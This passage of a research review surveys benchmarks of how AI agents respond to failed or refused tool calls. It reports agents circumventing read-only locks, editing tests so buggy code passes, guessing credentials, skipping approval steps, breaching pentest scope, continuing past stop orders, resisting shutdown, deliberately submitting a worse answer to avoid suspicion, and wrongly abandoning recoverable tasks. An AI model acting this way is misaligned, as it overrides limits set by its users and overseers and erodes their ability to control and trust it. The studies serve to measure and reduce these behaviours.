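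An agent that retries an action after a timeout can perform it twice. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that retried without checking often repeated actions that had already succeeded. One protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and act only once. It works only if the agent sends the same key again. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found in *RetryBench* that GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when a second key in the prompt was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the second key was labelled "Candidate recovery key".

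### How the record of a failure affects the next call

Ji's advice to leave failed calls in the conversation assumes that a model that sees the error will do something else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this assumption on six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each test item contained a faulty call to a simulated office tool, for example one with a missing argument. Gumaan measured how probable the model found that exact call before and after the failure entered the conversation:

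gain = log p(call, before the attempt) − log p(call, after the failure)

A positive gain means that the failure made the call less likely, as it should. The gain was negative for all six models. On average, each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable. When Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

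To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that did not indicate whether the call had worked. The neutral version still produced 83% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying text already in their context. Shortening the error or adding a correction made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed call inside the error message made repetition slightly more likely, presumably because the call then appeared twice.

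Gumaan also let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks by itself, always choosing the most probable next token.

| What the host did after a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure exactly | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Kept both, with a standing instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
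| Deleted both | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Kept both, but prevented the model from writing the same call | 8% | 12% | 42% |

Deleting the failure was the worst option because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the bad call, and the model made the same call again. This would probably happen less often if the host added some randomness to the model's choices. The two methods that removed or blocked the text of the call reduced repetition, but neither helped the model solve more tasks. The instruction did help the model solve more tasks, although its effect on repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

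The effect seems to reverse in larger models. Woo and colleagues calculated the same gain for most of their open models, which range from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and found that it was positive on average. The failure reduced the probability of each token of the failed call to roughly 0.6 times its earlier value, although it made the call more likely in about 12% of cases. Their analysis was exploratory, and neither study included the leading commercial models. Gumaan's failures were also mistakes in the calls, not refusals. A host should probably replace a refused call with a description of the refusal if the model is very small, but the advice to leave the call in the conversation still holds for larger models.

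### How often agents repeat calls

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (the Loud/Quiet benchmark), Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks and introduced one fault into each run. After the fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% of runs with a missing tool, 17.6% with a renamed argument, 21.4% with a timeout and 22.2% with a wrong value that looked normal. They made three identical calls in a row in only 0.8–1.8% of runs, so they usually changed something between calls. Some of these calls may not have been retries, because opening three different files in a row also counts. Kraishan gives no comparable rate for runs without a fault.

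Other tests found exact repetition far more often. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that two unnamed models made the same call on three or more consecutive turns in 12.4% and 28.9% of runs. One agent got stuck repeating that it was giving up. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash repeated at least one call exactly in 30–45% of tasks when it chose one step at a time. When it planned further ahead, the rate was 1.9% on one set of tasks and 5.9% on another. How a host organises the work can evidently matter as much as the model.

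Those rates cover many kinds of failure. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents repeated a refused call at least twice in 22% of runs where a file was locked or a service required a login. Across all lasting failures, agents that repeated a failing call three or more times gave the right answer in 10.9% of runs, compared with 45.1% for those that repeated it once or not at all. The repeats may not have caused the poor results, since an agent that quickly found another source had no reason to keep trying. The persistent agents reported the failure or gave no answer in 82.2% of their runs, and invented a result in only 7.0%.

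*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes an extreme case. Grok 4.6 only had to report an order's status, but it asked the simulated customer for a PIN that the task did not require. It then submitted the PIN 18 times, and the system rejected it every time. During this loop, the agent also looked up the order and found that it had been delivered, but it never told the customer and kept asking for the same credentials until the ten-minute limit.

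### Boundary-Bench

The experiment by Davidovich and colleagues with restricted coding agents shows the cost of such obstacles on a larger scale. Its benchmark, Boundary-Bench, takes its 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of programming and system administration jobs. Each of the twelve pairs of model and host attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

1. **Open:** the agent has administrator rights, unrestricted network access and permission to write anywhere.
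2. **Ordinary user:** the agent loses its administrator rights.
3. **Strictest:** the agent also loses access to all but a fixed list of about 200 internet domains, and can write only to its workspace and a few other folders. No program it starts can gain extra privileges.

The operating system enforces these policies, and the agents discover them only through errors, such as a bare "403" code from a blocked website.

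The table compares the strictest policy with the open one, first on all 89 tasks and then on the 82 that remain solvable.

| Model and host | Success lost, 89 tasks (points) | Cost increase, 89 tasks | Success lost, 82 tasks (points) | Cost increase, 82 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 7.1 | 167.3% | 2.4 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 9.7 | 29% | 3.2 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 11.2 | 19% | 4.0 | 11% |
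| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 11.6 | 33% | 4.1 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 12.3 | 35% | 6.1 | 36% |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 15.4 | 36% | 10.9 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 15.7 | 23% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 16.5 | 34% | 11.8 | 25% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 17.6 | 47% | 12.2 | 20% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 17.6 | 31% | 13.0 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 18.0 | 16.0% | 12.2 | 9% |
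| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 18.3 | 21% | 13.5 | 20% |

Every pair of model and host solved fewer tasks and cost more. Grok 4.5 lost the least success but its cost rose by far the most, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest cost increase and almost the largest loss of success. The host also affected the cost increase, which was 98% instead of 167% when the researchers ran Grok 4.5 in Codex. With only three attempts per task, small differences between pairs mean little.

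### Solvable and impossible tasks

A failure under a strict policy might be the agent's fault, or the policy might have made the task impossible. To separate the two, Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's official solution under the strictest policy. The official solution still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32, they wrote a new one that followed the policy. The last seven had no permitted solution. Six of them require the agent to put something in a location the policy has locked, and the seventh needs a file from a blocked website.

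| Type of task | Success, open → strictest | Runs with a blocked action | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official solution still works (50) | 73.8% → 71.8% | 14.4% | 0.95 |
| Needs a different solution (32) | 70.3% → 54.5% | 51.6% | 3.81 |
| Impossible (7) | No valid success possible | 67.8% | 10.18 |

(A blocked action is a single operation that the policy refused. The last two columns cover only runs with complete records under the strictest policy.)

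The policy barely affected success on the first 50 tasks. On the next 32, agents had to find a new method, and successful runs used 70% more tokens than comparable unrestricted runs. That extra work was worthwhile when it produced a permitted solution.

Running all twelve pairs once on the seven impossible tasks cost about $75 under the open policy and $200 under the strictest, although the extra work could achieve nothing. Grok 4.5's cost on these tasks rose from $1.28 to $47.85, which accounts for 60% of its total cost increase. The best response was to identify the obstacle and report it, but Boundary-Bench gives an agent that does so promptly and clearly the same zero as one that runs out of time.

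The checker passed 13 runs on the task that needed the blocked file, because it tested only whether the answer contained the expected number. In one of these runs the agent had never obtained the data, so the number may have come from its training.

### What the blocked actions show

Under the strictest policy, 2,051 of the 3,204 runs had complete records, and 675 of these contained at least one blocked action. Network refusals occurred in 500 runs, with an average of 10.5 in each. Privilege refusals occurred in 283 runs, with an average of 1.4 in each. The 158 runs with a refused write had one each.

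About 62% of network refusals involved a site that had already refused the agent in the same run. In one run, the agent returned to the same site 86 times. The model may not have chosen to make all these attempts, because programs that install software often retry downloads automatically. Automatic retries may also explain much of the difference between blocked sites and locked files, which agents never tried again after a refusal. Davidovich and colleagues suggest that a file-system error seems more final than a network error. Both explanations are plausible, and the records don't distinguish between them.

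On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, agents succeeded in 46.7% of runs with a blocked action and 66.2% of runs without one. The blocked actions did not necessarily cause the failures, since harder tasks may lead to more of both. On the 50 tasks where the official solution still worked, successful runs contained more blocked actions on average than failed ones (1.04 against 0.67). Only 213 of Grok 4.5's 801 runs across the three policies had complete records, so the pair with the largest cost increase contributes relatively little to these figures.

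The number of blocked actions is a poor measure of how much a policy reduces agents' success. Removing administrator rights alone produced 482 blocked actions, while the strictest policy produced 5,800. Yet overall success on the solvable tasks fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when agents lost those rights, and was only slightly lower, at 65.1%, under the strictest policy.

### Telling persistence from waste

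To find out where the extra money went, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strictest policy. Under the policy, the typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks. Success stayed at about 84% on one but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. In nearly all cases, the added cost came from building tools from source code or finding substitute data, not from repeating refused calls. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so a run's cost and length don't indicate whether the effort was useful.

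A better test is what changed between attempts. Waiting before repeating a call gives a temporary fault time to clear, and correcting an argument changes the call itself. Trying another source can also be legitimate. In one Boundary-Bench task, agents needed an add-on for the statistics program R, but their requests to the usual download sites were refused. They tried other sites until they found one that had the add-on and that the policy allowed. This respected the limit because the policy restricted which sites they could contact, not which software they could have.

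After a call has been explicitly denied, repeating it makes sense only if the reason for the denial no longer applies, for instance because Finance has approved the budget. A host can cap repeated denials to limit how long a loop runs, but an agent can often recognise much sooner that it cannot complete the task. In six of the seven impossible tasks, the instructions specified where the work had to go. Once the agent had confirmed that it could not write there, it had enough information to stop and tell the user.

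## Reaching a forbidden result by another route

An agent that responds to a refused call by trying something different may get around the restriction, for example by writing a new copy of the budget into board-papers when it cannot use move_file. Repeating the refused call wastes time and money but leaves the restriction intact.

### A bug in a locked file

CircumEval (2026) tests how often coding agents reach a forbidden result by another route. For each of eight tasks, the researchers planted a small bug in FastAPI, a Python framework for building web services. They made one file (in one task, a whole folder) read-only and asked the agent for an ordinary repair. The agent had no administrator rights, so it could not lift the lock. The request did not mention the lock, so the agent learned of it only from a permission error when it tried to write.

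In five tasks, the researchers locked the source code that contained the bug. The tests, short programs that check how the code behaves, were correct, and the agent could edit them. In the other three tasks, the researchers locked a test that passed only if the code had the bug, and left the source code editable. The agent could fix the bug, but the locked test would then fail. Either way, the user wanted a passing test and the agent had no legitimate way to produce one. It should have done the permitted part of the job, then told the user which file was locked and what needed changing.

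A run counted as a circumvention only if the agent got around the lock and the test passed at the end. Across 30 runs per task, Claude Opus 4.6 got around locked source code in 100% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 89% and GPT-5.4 in 99%. With a locked test, the rates were 40%, 66% and 94%. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex, with each host's usual instructions, so the rates reflect both the model and its host.

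In nearly every run, the agent first tried to remove the protection. The operating system blocked this, so the agent looked for something the lock did not cover. Most of the workarounds correctly fixed the bug through an unprotected part of the project. A smaller number altered a test so that the faulty code would pass. A correct fix at least gives the user working software, although whoever locked the file did not approve the change and may not notice it. Altering the test leaves the bug in place and disables the check that would have revealed it.

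Agents respected locked tests more often than locked source code. The researchers suggest this is because an agent facing a locked test can still repair the code, so it has something to show the user even if the test fails. With locked source code, it can only go around the lock or report failure.

A repeat of the experiment used Datasette, a program for exploring and publishing data, with four tasks and 20 runs of each. Both Claude models got around locked source code in every run. One got around locked tests in 35 of 40 runs and the other in 36. GPT-5.4 never got around the lock in three of the tasks but got around it in 19 of 20 runs of the fourth. So the Claude results are not specific to FastAPI, while GPT-5.4's behaviour depends heavily on the task. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often any of these agents would do this in everyday work.

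Making the tests read-only did reduce cheating in ImpossibleBench, an earlier benchmark by Zhong and colleagues (2025), but did not eliminate it. The benchmark's tests contradict the written specification, and the agent is told to follow the specification, so it can pass only by cheating.

### Six versions of the request

CircumEval also varied the user's request. Two versions resembled what developers normally write: a bug report that named the failing test, and a pasted error log ending with "can you fix this?" The other four added an instruction to the bug report. The table shows how often each agent got around the lock, with 30 runs per task for the plain bug report and ten for each of the other versions.

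| Request | Locked source: Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Locked test: Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bug report | 100% | 89% | 99% | 40% | 66% | 94% |
| Pasted error log | 98% | 94% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Bug report and "Don't edit read only files" | 100% | 100% | 46% | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| Bug report and a ban on workarounds | 24% | 22% | 94% | 0% | 3% | 33% |
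| Bug report, the ban, and an order to report the issue and stop | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bug report and a request to stop and report if the bug is in a read-only file | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction "Don't edit read only files" had no useful effect on the Claude models when the source code was locked. The agents often took it literally. A workaround leaves the locked file untouched, so it follows the instruction's wording but defeats its obvious purpose.

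The ban on workarounds helped the Claude models considerably, but GPT-5.4 did worse with it than with the milder warning, partly because of its wording. The ban told the agent not to "attempt to get access to it and create workarounds", and agents sometimes concluded that they should leave the file alone and create a workaround instead. The researchers concede that the grammar allows this reading, so that row of the table partly measures how models interpret an ambiguous instruction.

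Only the two versions with an instruction to stop and report worked for every model, with no circumventions in 480 runs. A ban rules out some ways of finishing the job, but the agent still has to satisfy the user's request. An instruction to stop and report gives it another way to finish. Woo and colleagues got a similar result by putting "Tell the user what happened" in the error message, so the user doesn't have to foresee the obstacle.

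Pasting in an error log that didn't mention permissions cut GPT-5.4's rate on locked source code from 99% to 10% but barely affected the Claude models. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference or for the size of the drop. Since a seemingly irrelevant change can matter this much, a rate measured with one wording is weak evidence of the rate with another.

### Is a read-only file a prohibition?

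One could object that the agents in CircumEval did nothing wrong. A file can become read-only by accident, for instance when an administrator's program creates it, and the error message doesn't include the reason. The user has also explicitly asked for the repair. Davidovich and colleagues built tests on roughly this view, rewarding agents for finding a permitted way around a blocked operation.

Some of the evidence supports the objection. The agents stopped every time the user told them to, which would be unlikely if they were determined to evade locks. The models that Lian and colleagues tested also took another route far less often after an explained denial than after an unexplained failure. A good part of what CircumEval measures is therefore probably the agents' uncertainty about what the lock means.

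Uncertainty does not explain all of this behaviour. A user who writes "Don't edit read only files" evidently knows such files exist and wants them left alone, yet both Claude models got around locked source code in every run. Lian and colleagues stated the policy in every denial, so the models could not have violated it by accident, but they still sometimes produced the forbidden effect, even without a recovery hint. Their models and tasks differed from those in CircumEval, so subtracting one set of rates from the other would not show how much of the behaviour is due to ambiguity.

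By the third or fourth refusal, the agents in CircumEval also had more reason to doubt that the file had been locked by accident. Someone who locks a file by accident can usually unlock it from the same account, but this file belonged to the administrator account, and the system refused each attempt to remove the protection.

Even if the lock's meaning stays unclear, the objection is a better reason to ask the user than to go ahead, since going ahead may change the behaviour of code that someone wanted to protect.

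A better criticism of the scoring is that it ignores what the agent tells the user. An agent that writes "I could not edit the file, so I overrode the function elsewhere, and you may want to undo this" gets the same mark as one that uses the same workaround but reports an ordinary repair, even though only the first gives the user a fair chance to reverse the override. The test would be more informative if it scored disclosure separately.

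### Risky substitutes after an ordinary fault

Agents can also do something forbidden without having been refused first. After a fault, switching to another tool is often right, and in some setups it is the agents' most common response. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) recorded what agents did immediately after 1,302 failed calls in three setups. In one of them, MCPBench, they called a different tool 68% of the time, retried the same tool 21% of the time and made no further call in the remaining 11%. In the other two, they tended to end the run with a text answer.

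When an agent replaces an unavailable tool with another, the second tool may lack a safeguard that came with the first. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file and verify an authorisation before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent could use another scanner or upload the file directly without an equivalent check. The file is uploaded either way, so a user who looks only at the result can't tell which route the agent took.

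In *Recovery Gone Too Far*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "risky fallback" for a substitute call that may overstep the task's boundary. According to Lian and colleagues' summary of the study, agents crossed that boundary in 23–97% of risky scenarios after ordinary faults such as a rate limit. The scenarios were designed to be risky, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents do this in normal work.

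Whether a substitute is safe can depend on the state of what it acts on. A forced push, for example, replaces the shared version of a software project with the agent's own. This is harmless if nobody else has contributed since the agent last looked, but it may erase a colleague's work if somebody has. The failed tool's error message doesn't show whether anyone has, so the agent has to check before it acts. Wang and colleagues propose a monitor that withholds the substitute call once, which presumably gives the agent a reason to check.

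Other substitutes are always improper. *Knowing When to Stop* placed coding agents behind barriers that would not clear. Gemini Flash had the highest rate of unsafe requests, at 18.0% of its runs, and it guessed credentials in 16.4%. Guessing a password can't reasonably count as recovery, because a password prompt isn't ambiguous in the way a read-only file is.

### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

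A related habit is choosing a more powerful tool than the task requires when the agent has permission to use every tool. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three of the tools are ordinary, and three have more authority, wider reach or fewer safeguards.

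In one scenario, the user wants to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The ordinary tools do this through the personnel department's normal procedure, with its checks and notifications. The stronger tools write directly to the database, skip the department's processing, or use master credentials to update every company directory at once.

The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second call works. The agent has up to five turns. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

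Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was highest for two small models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama 3.1 8B (55.9%), and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool more often after ordinary tools had failed. It chose one straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

If anything, these rates understate the problem, because an agent that tries each ordinary tool once before turning to a stronger one does not count as over-privileged, even though repeating an ordinary call would have worked.

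The models' choices also depended on the kind of extra power the tools gave them. Qwen3.5-397B made an over-privileged choice in 45.7% of the scenarios where the stronger tools bypassed a validation or approval step, but in only 13.1% of those where they affected more people or systems than necessary. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern. This is a risk for a company that relies on an approval procedure, because an agent with direct access to the database may skip the procedure after one maintenance error. No rule blocks the agent in that case, so the log won't contain a denial.

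Agents may choose tools with more privilege than a task needs because they don't know how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by adding a note such as "administer, cost 8/10" to each tool's description. They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. The notes reduced over-privileged choices in every model that made them at a measurable rate. The largest drop, 19.3 percentage points, halved that model's rate. Notes about response times in the same format had no such effect, so the models were responding to the privilege information and not just to extra text.

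On most models, however, the notes mainly delayed the agent's use of the stronger tool until each ordinary tool had failed once. The notes worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least powerful tool that was sufficient. With both, the share of scenarios that the agent completed without any stronger tool rose on seven of the eight models. The best result was a rise from 18.8% to 51.1%. In almost half the scenarios, the agent still either failed to finish or used a stronger tool than it needed.

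### Reports from real use

Researchers built the situations in all these tests to tempt the agent, but developers and users report similar behaviour outside them. OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use and has described them as at times "overly eager to work around restrictions" when a user has set them a goal. Claude Code's public repository contains hundreds of reports from users that the agent deleted or changed important files, or acted without their authorisation.

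Developers also describe such incidents in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing and behaviour. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, obtained the correct answers to a research task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might have looked suspicious. This goes further than the workarounds in CircumEval because the agent tried to hide what it had done.

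Such accounts show that the behaviour occurs outside purpose-built tests, but not how common it is, because nobody has published the number of sessions in which an agent met a restriction and stopped.

An overeager action is often hard to reverse. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in agent software, such as undoing changes or resuming from a saved state. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Rolling back changes fully succeeded in one of 15 reports. People are probably more likely to write about a recovery that went wrong, so the true success rate may be higher. But none of the 26 coding hosts in the study offered a way to compensate for effects outside the system, such as a payment, so the agent has to stop before causing them.

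### Does training reward completion too much?

The CircumEval researchers suspect that training is the cause. Developers improve coding models through reinforcement learning that rewards results a program can check, such as passing tests. The training tasks probably include few cases where the best outcome is to leave a test failing and report it honestly. A model trained this way could learn to treat anything that prevents a pass as an obstacle to get around. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) had already proposed that agents have "a strong bias toward action completion" and that explicitly letting them quit would make them safer.

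Several findings fit this explanation. Agents went around locks less often when they could finish part of the job, and never when the user made stopping part of the request. In *Knowing When to Stop*, agents that had gathered enough evidence to conclude that a barrier was lasting still used an average of 54.4% of their remaining budget on tool calls.

The incentive also exists in published benchmarks. *Bench2Robust* (2026) includes impossible scenarios, where every route is blocked and the agent should escalate the problem. The researchers could use these for training but not for scoring, because the benchmarks they built on give no completion credit for unsolvable tasks. Boundary-Bench likewise gives a score of zero to an agent that promptly reports an impossible task. Companies may train on different rewards from those in public benchmarks.

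Other findings fit less well with the idea that training produced a general drive to finish. GPT-5.4 goes around locked source code in 99% of runs on FastAPI but in none on Datasette. Agents also give up when they shouldn't. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes models that "misattribute recoverable glitches as terminal obstacles" and then explain at length why the task failed. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents mostly admitted failure after an outright denial, but were more likely to invent an answer when tools returned partial data. A drive to finish may well exist, but it evidently does not always determine what agents do.

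None of these studies changed the reward for completing a task and then measured workarounds, which would be the direct test. The closest evidence concerns a related failure. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on solvable tasks increased tool hallucination, in which a model invents access rather than getting around a restriction.

Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of training on small models. The first, which taught the models to refuse harmful requests, cut one model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but that model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A second model's rate fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Learning to refuse harmful requests apparently does little to teach a model which route to take when a request is acceptable.

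The second kind rewarded the route as well as the result. The models first learned from worked examples and then practised with rewards. Completing the task with an ordinary tool earned the highest reward, and using a stronger tool without trying an ordinary one drew the largest penalty. A failed run could still earn partial credit if the agent had explored the ordinary tools without escalating unnecessarily. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on three general tests barely changed.

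That result shows that training can change which route a model prefers, but not that rewards for completion created the original preference, since the worked examples may have caused much of the change. To test that explanation, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same coding tasks, some with locked files. One copy would earn a reward only when the tests passed, and the other would also earn one for accurately reporting that it could not proceed. If the first copy went around new locks much more often than the second, that would support the explanation.

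## Limits stated only in words, and orders to stop

When a limit is stated only in words, the only safeguard is the agent's decision to follow it, whereas a locked file produces an error. Organisations rely on stated limits because they are much easier to write than a technical block for every case. Agents also often use a person's credentials, and a server that can't distinguish the two can't block the agent without blocking the person.

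### A notice at the login

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether agents obey a notice on a server that would let them in anyway. The idea comes from robots.txt, a file listing pages that a website's owner asks automated visitors to avoid, though they can ignore it. Munirathinam's notice, shown when the agent logged in, stated that the server was in live use and that automated access was prohibited. It also asked any AI agent to disconnect and report the notice to its operator.

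The task was harmless. The agent had to log in and report how full the server's main disk was, and its credentials worked. In the control runs, Munirathinam hid the notice. In a third version, the agent saw the notice, but its system prompt said that the server's owner had authorised the check.

| Agent | No notice | Notice | Notice, with the owner's authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Completed 5 of 5 | Withdrew in 5 of 5 | Withdrew in 1 of 5 |
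| GPT-4o-mini | Completed 5 of 5 | Withdrew in 5 of 5 | Withdrew in 5 of 5 |
| Claude Code | – | Withdrew in 2 of 2 | Withdrew in 2 of 2 |

The Claude Code result depends on what counts as a withdrawal. In all four runs the agent ran the disk command, because the notice and the command's output arrived together. It then declined to continue and reported the notice, so Munirathinam counted each run as a withdrawal.

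These samples are tiny. A larger version of the test had 20 runs per model:

| Model | Year of release | Withdrew after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 11 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 0 of the 3 runs in which it saw the notice |

Llama produced garbled output and never connected in its other 17 runs. Without the notice, the five models completed the task in 98 of 100 runs, so the notice caused the withdrawals. GPT-4o was two years old when the study came out in June 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

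Munirathinam also tried two milder notices, one asking agents to slow down and one purely advisory. No agent withdrew in the 176 runs with these notices, so agents that withdrew after seeing the stronger notice were responding to its content and not just to an odd line of text. Agents asked to slow down sent about as many commands as agents that saw no notice, and no agent mentioned the advisory notice to the user.

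It isn't clear which agent behaved better when the owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o usually went ahead, which is reasonable because an owner can permit what a notice forbids. Claude Code treated the server's notice as more authoritative than a claim in its prompt. Munirathinam sees a benefit in this, since an attacker can also write "the owner has approved this". But the claim was in the system prompt, where operators normally put their instructions. Anyone who controls a server can also write a notice, and the agent can't verify either text. The owner can resolve the conflict by exempting the agent's account from the notice, as Munirathinam's version for Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many servers) allows.

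### An order to stop midway

In the second part of the study, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After their first or second command, they received an order to issue no further commands, report what they had done and return control to the operator. The order came at the end of a command's output in 20 runs and as a separate message in the conversation in another 20.

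In all 40 runs, the agents kept working after being ordered to stop. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. When the order appeared in a command's output, no agent mentioned it. When it was a separate message, the agent acknowledged it in all 20 runs, typically after finishing the work.

Munirathinam then repeated the test with the order to stop in the command output. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none of 20 runs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16. GPT-4o-mini had obeyed the login notice in every run, and Gemini in only 11 of 20. How well a model obeys one kind of stated limit is evidently a poor predictor of how well it obeys another.

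The agents that carried on did so even though the order explicitly ruled out further commands. Only a couple of harmless, read-only commands remained, so finishing them before reporting the order was arguably closer to winding down than to defying it. Munirathinam accepts that the measure can't distinguish the two. But an agent with the same habit would do damage if the remaining commands deleted files.

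Other research suggests that unfinished work makes agents harder to stop. Munirathinam cites a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2025) with more than 100,000 runs, in which several models interfered with a shutdown to finish their task. They did so up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

A host can enforce a stop order without relying on the model. In a separate test with six models and a simulated task, Munirathinam had the host scan each tool result for the line that marks a stop order and end the run when it appeared. All 120 runs stopped, as the design guaranteed. When the agents decided whether to stop, 28 of 120 runs stopped, 20 of them with Gemini.

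A host that stops an agent abruptly may leave a job unfinished. If the agent has moved six of ten files, the user may not know which ones. Munirathinam's standard therefore lets an agent complete the smallest step that leaves things in a safe state. A host could order the agent to stop, allow it one or two steps to reach that state, and then cut it off. The host should also check where the order came from, because otherwise any web page containing the right words could stop the agent.

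### A scope written into the task

Companies hire security testers to attack their systems within an agreed scope, and a tester who goes outside it may be breaking the law. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents keep to such a scope. It used 30 simulated tests of web applications in which the agent had to recover a secret code. Recovering it always required going outside the scope, so an agent that respected the scope should have reported that it could not succeed.

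Each of eight models attempted every task nine times: three with permission to use any means, three with an informal scope statement and three with a formal one. Of the 2,160 runs, 1,440 had a scope statement. No technical controls enforced the scope.

Runs without a scope statement have no violation rate because the same actions were allowed, so the fair comparison is how often the agent recovered and submitted the code. In runs with a statement, every such success proves a violation. Some agents crossed the boundary without submitting anything, so another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the remaining runs for forbidden actions.

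| Model | Submitted the code, no scope statement | Submitted the code, with scope statement | All violations, with scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.8% | 23.3% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 39.4% |
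| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 13.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 24.4% |

The scope statement reduced the share of runs in which agents submitted the code from about half to 16%. Even with it, agents crossed the boundary in 558 of 1,440 runs (39%), and checking only submitted codes would have found 227 of these.

The figures in the last column are probably a little high. A human expert checked 100 of the runs without a submitted code and found no violation that the judging model had missed, but disagreed with 14 of the 50 violations it had reported. Correcting for this lowers the rate to 61.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

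In 46 runs, the agent obtained the code by crossing the boundary but didn't submit it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents realise at this point that they had left the scope and spend their remaining turns looking for a permitted route. That is better than submitting the code, but a real client's system would already have been breached.

More capable models were not consistently better or worse at staying in scope. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more unrestricted tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and violated the scope less than half as often. Trinity's low violation rate is weaker evidence that it respected the scope, because it could rarely reach the code even when it was allowed to.

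Agents could succeed at each task only by violating the scope, so these rates reflect the greatest possible pressure to do so. Agents with a permitted route to the same goal would probably violate the scope less. The tasks also resemble hacking competitions, so agents might violate the scope more than they would with a real client because they think they are playing a game, or less because they suspect a test.

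### A refusal from a superior

An earlier study, *Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), had 12 models play roles in fictional crises, such as the decision-maker of a country at war, who could launch a nuclear strike. In the main simulations, the agent had full authority to act. It could ask a superior for permission first, but the superior always refused. Most models took the catastrophic action in some runs, at rates from 13% to 99%. In up to 80% of those runs, depending on the model and scenario, the agent had already asked and been refused.

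Xu and colleagues then removed GPT-4o's authority by telling it that it needed the superior's permission, and ran each of four scenarios 1,000 times. The agent went ahead after an explicit refusal in 4 of the 4,000 runs and without asking in another 12. When the superior avoided giving a clear answer, the agent went ahead after asking in 10 runs and without asking in 2.

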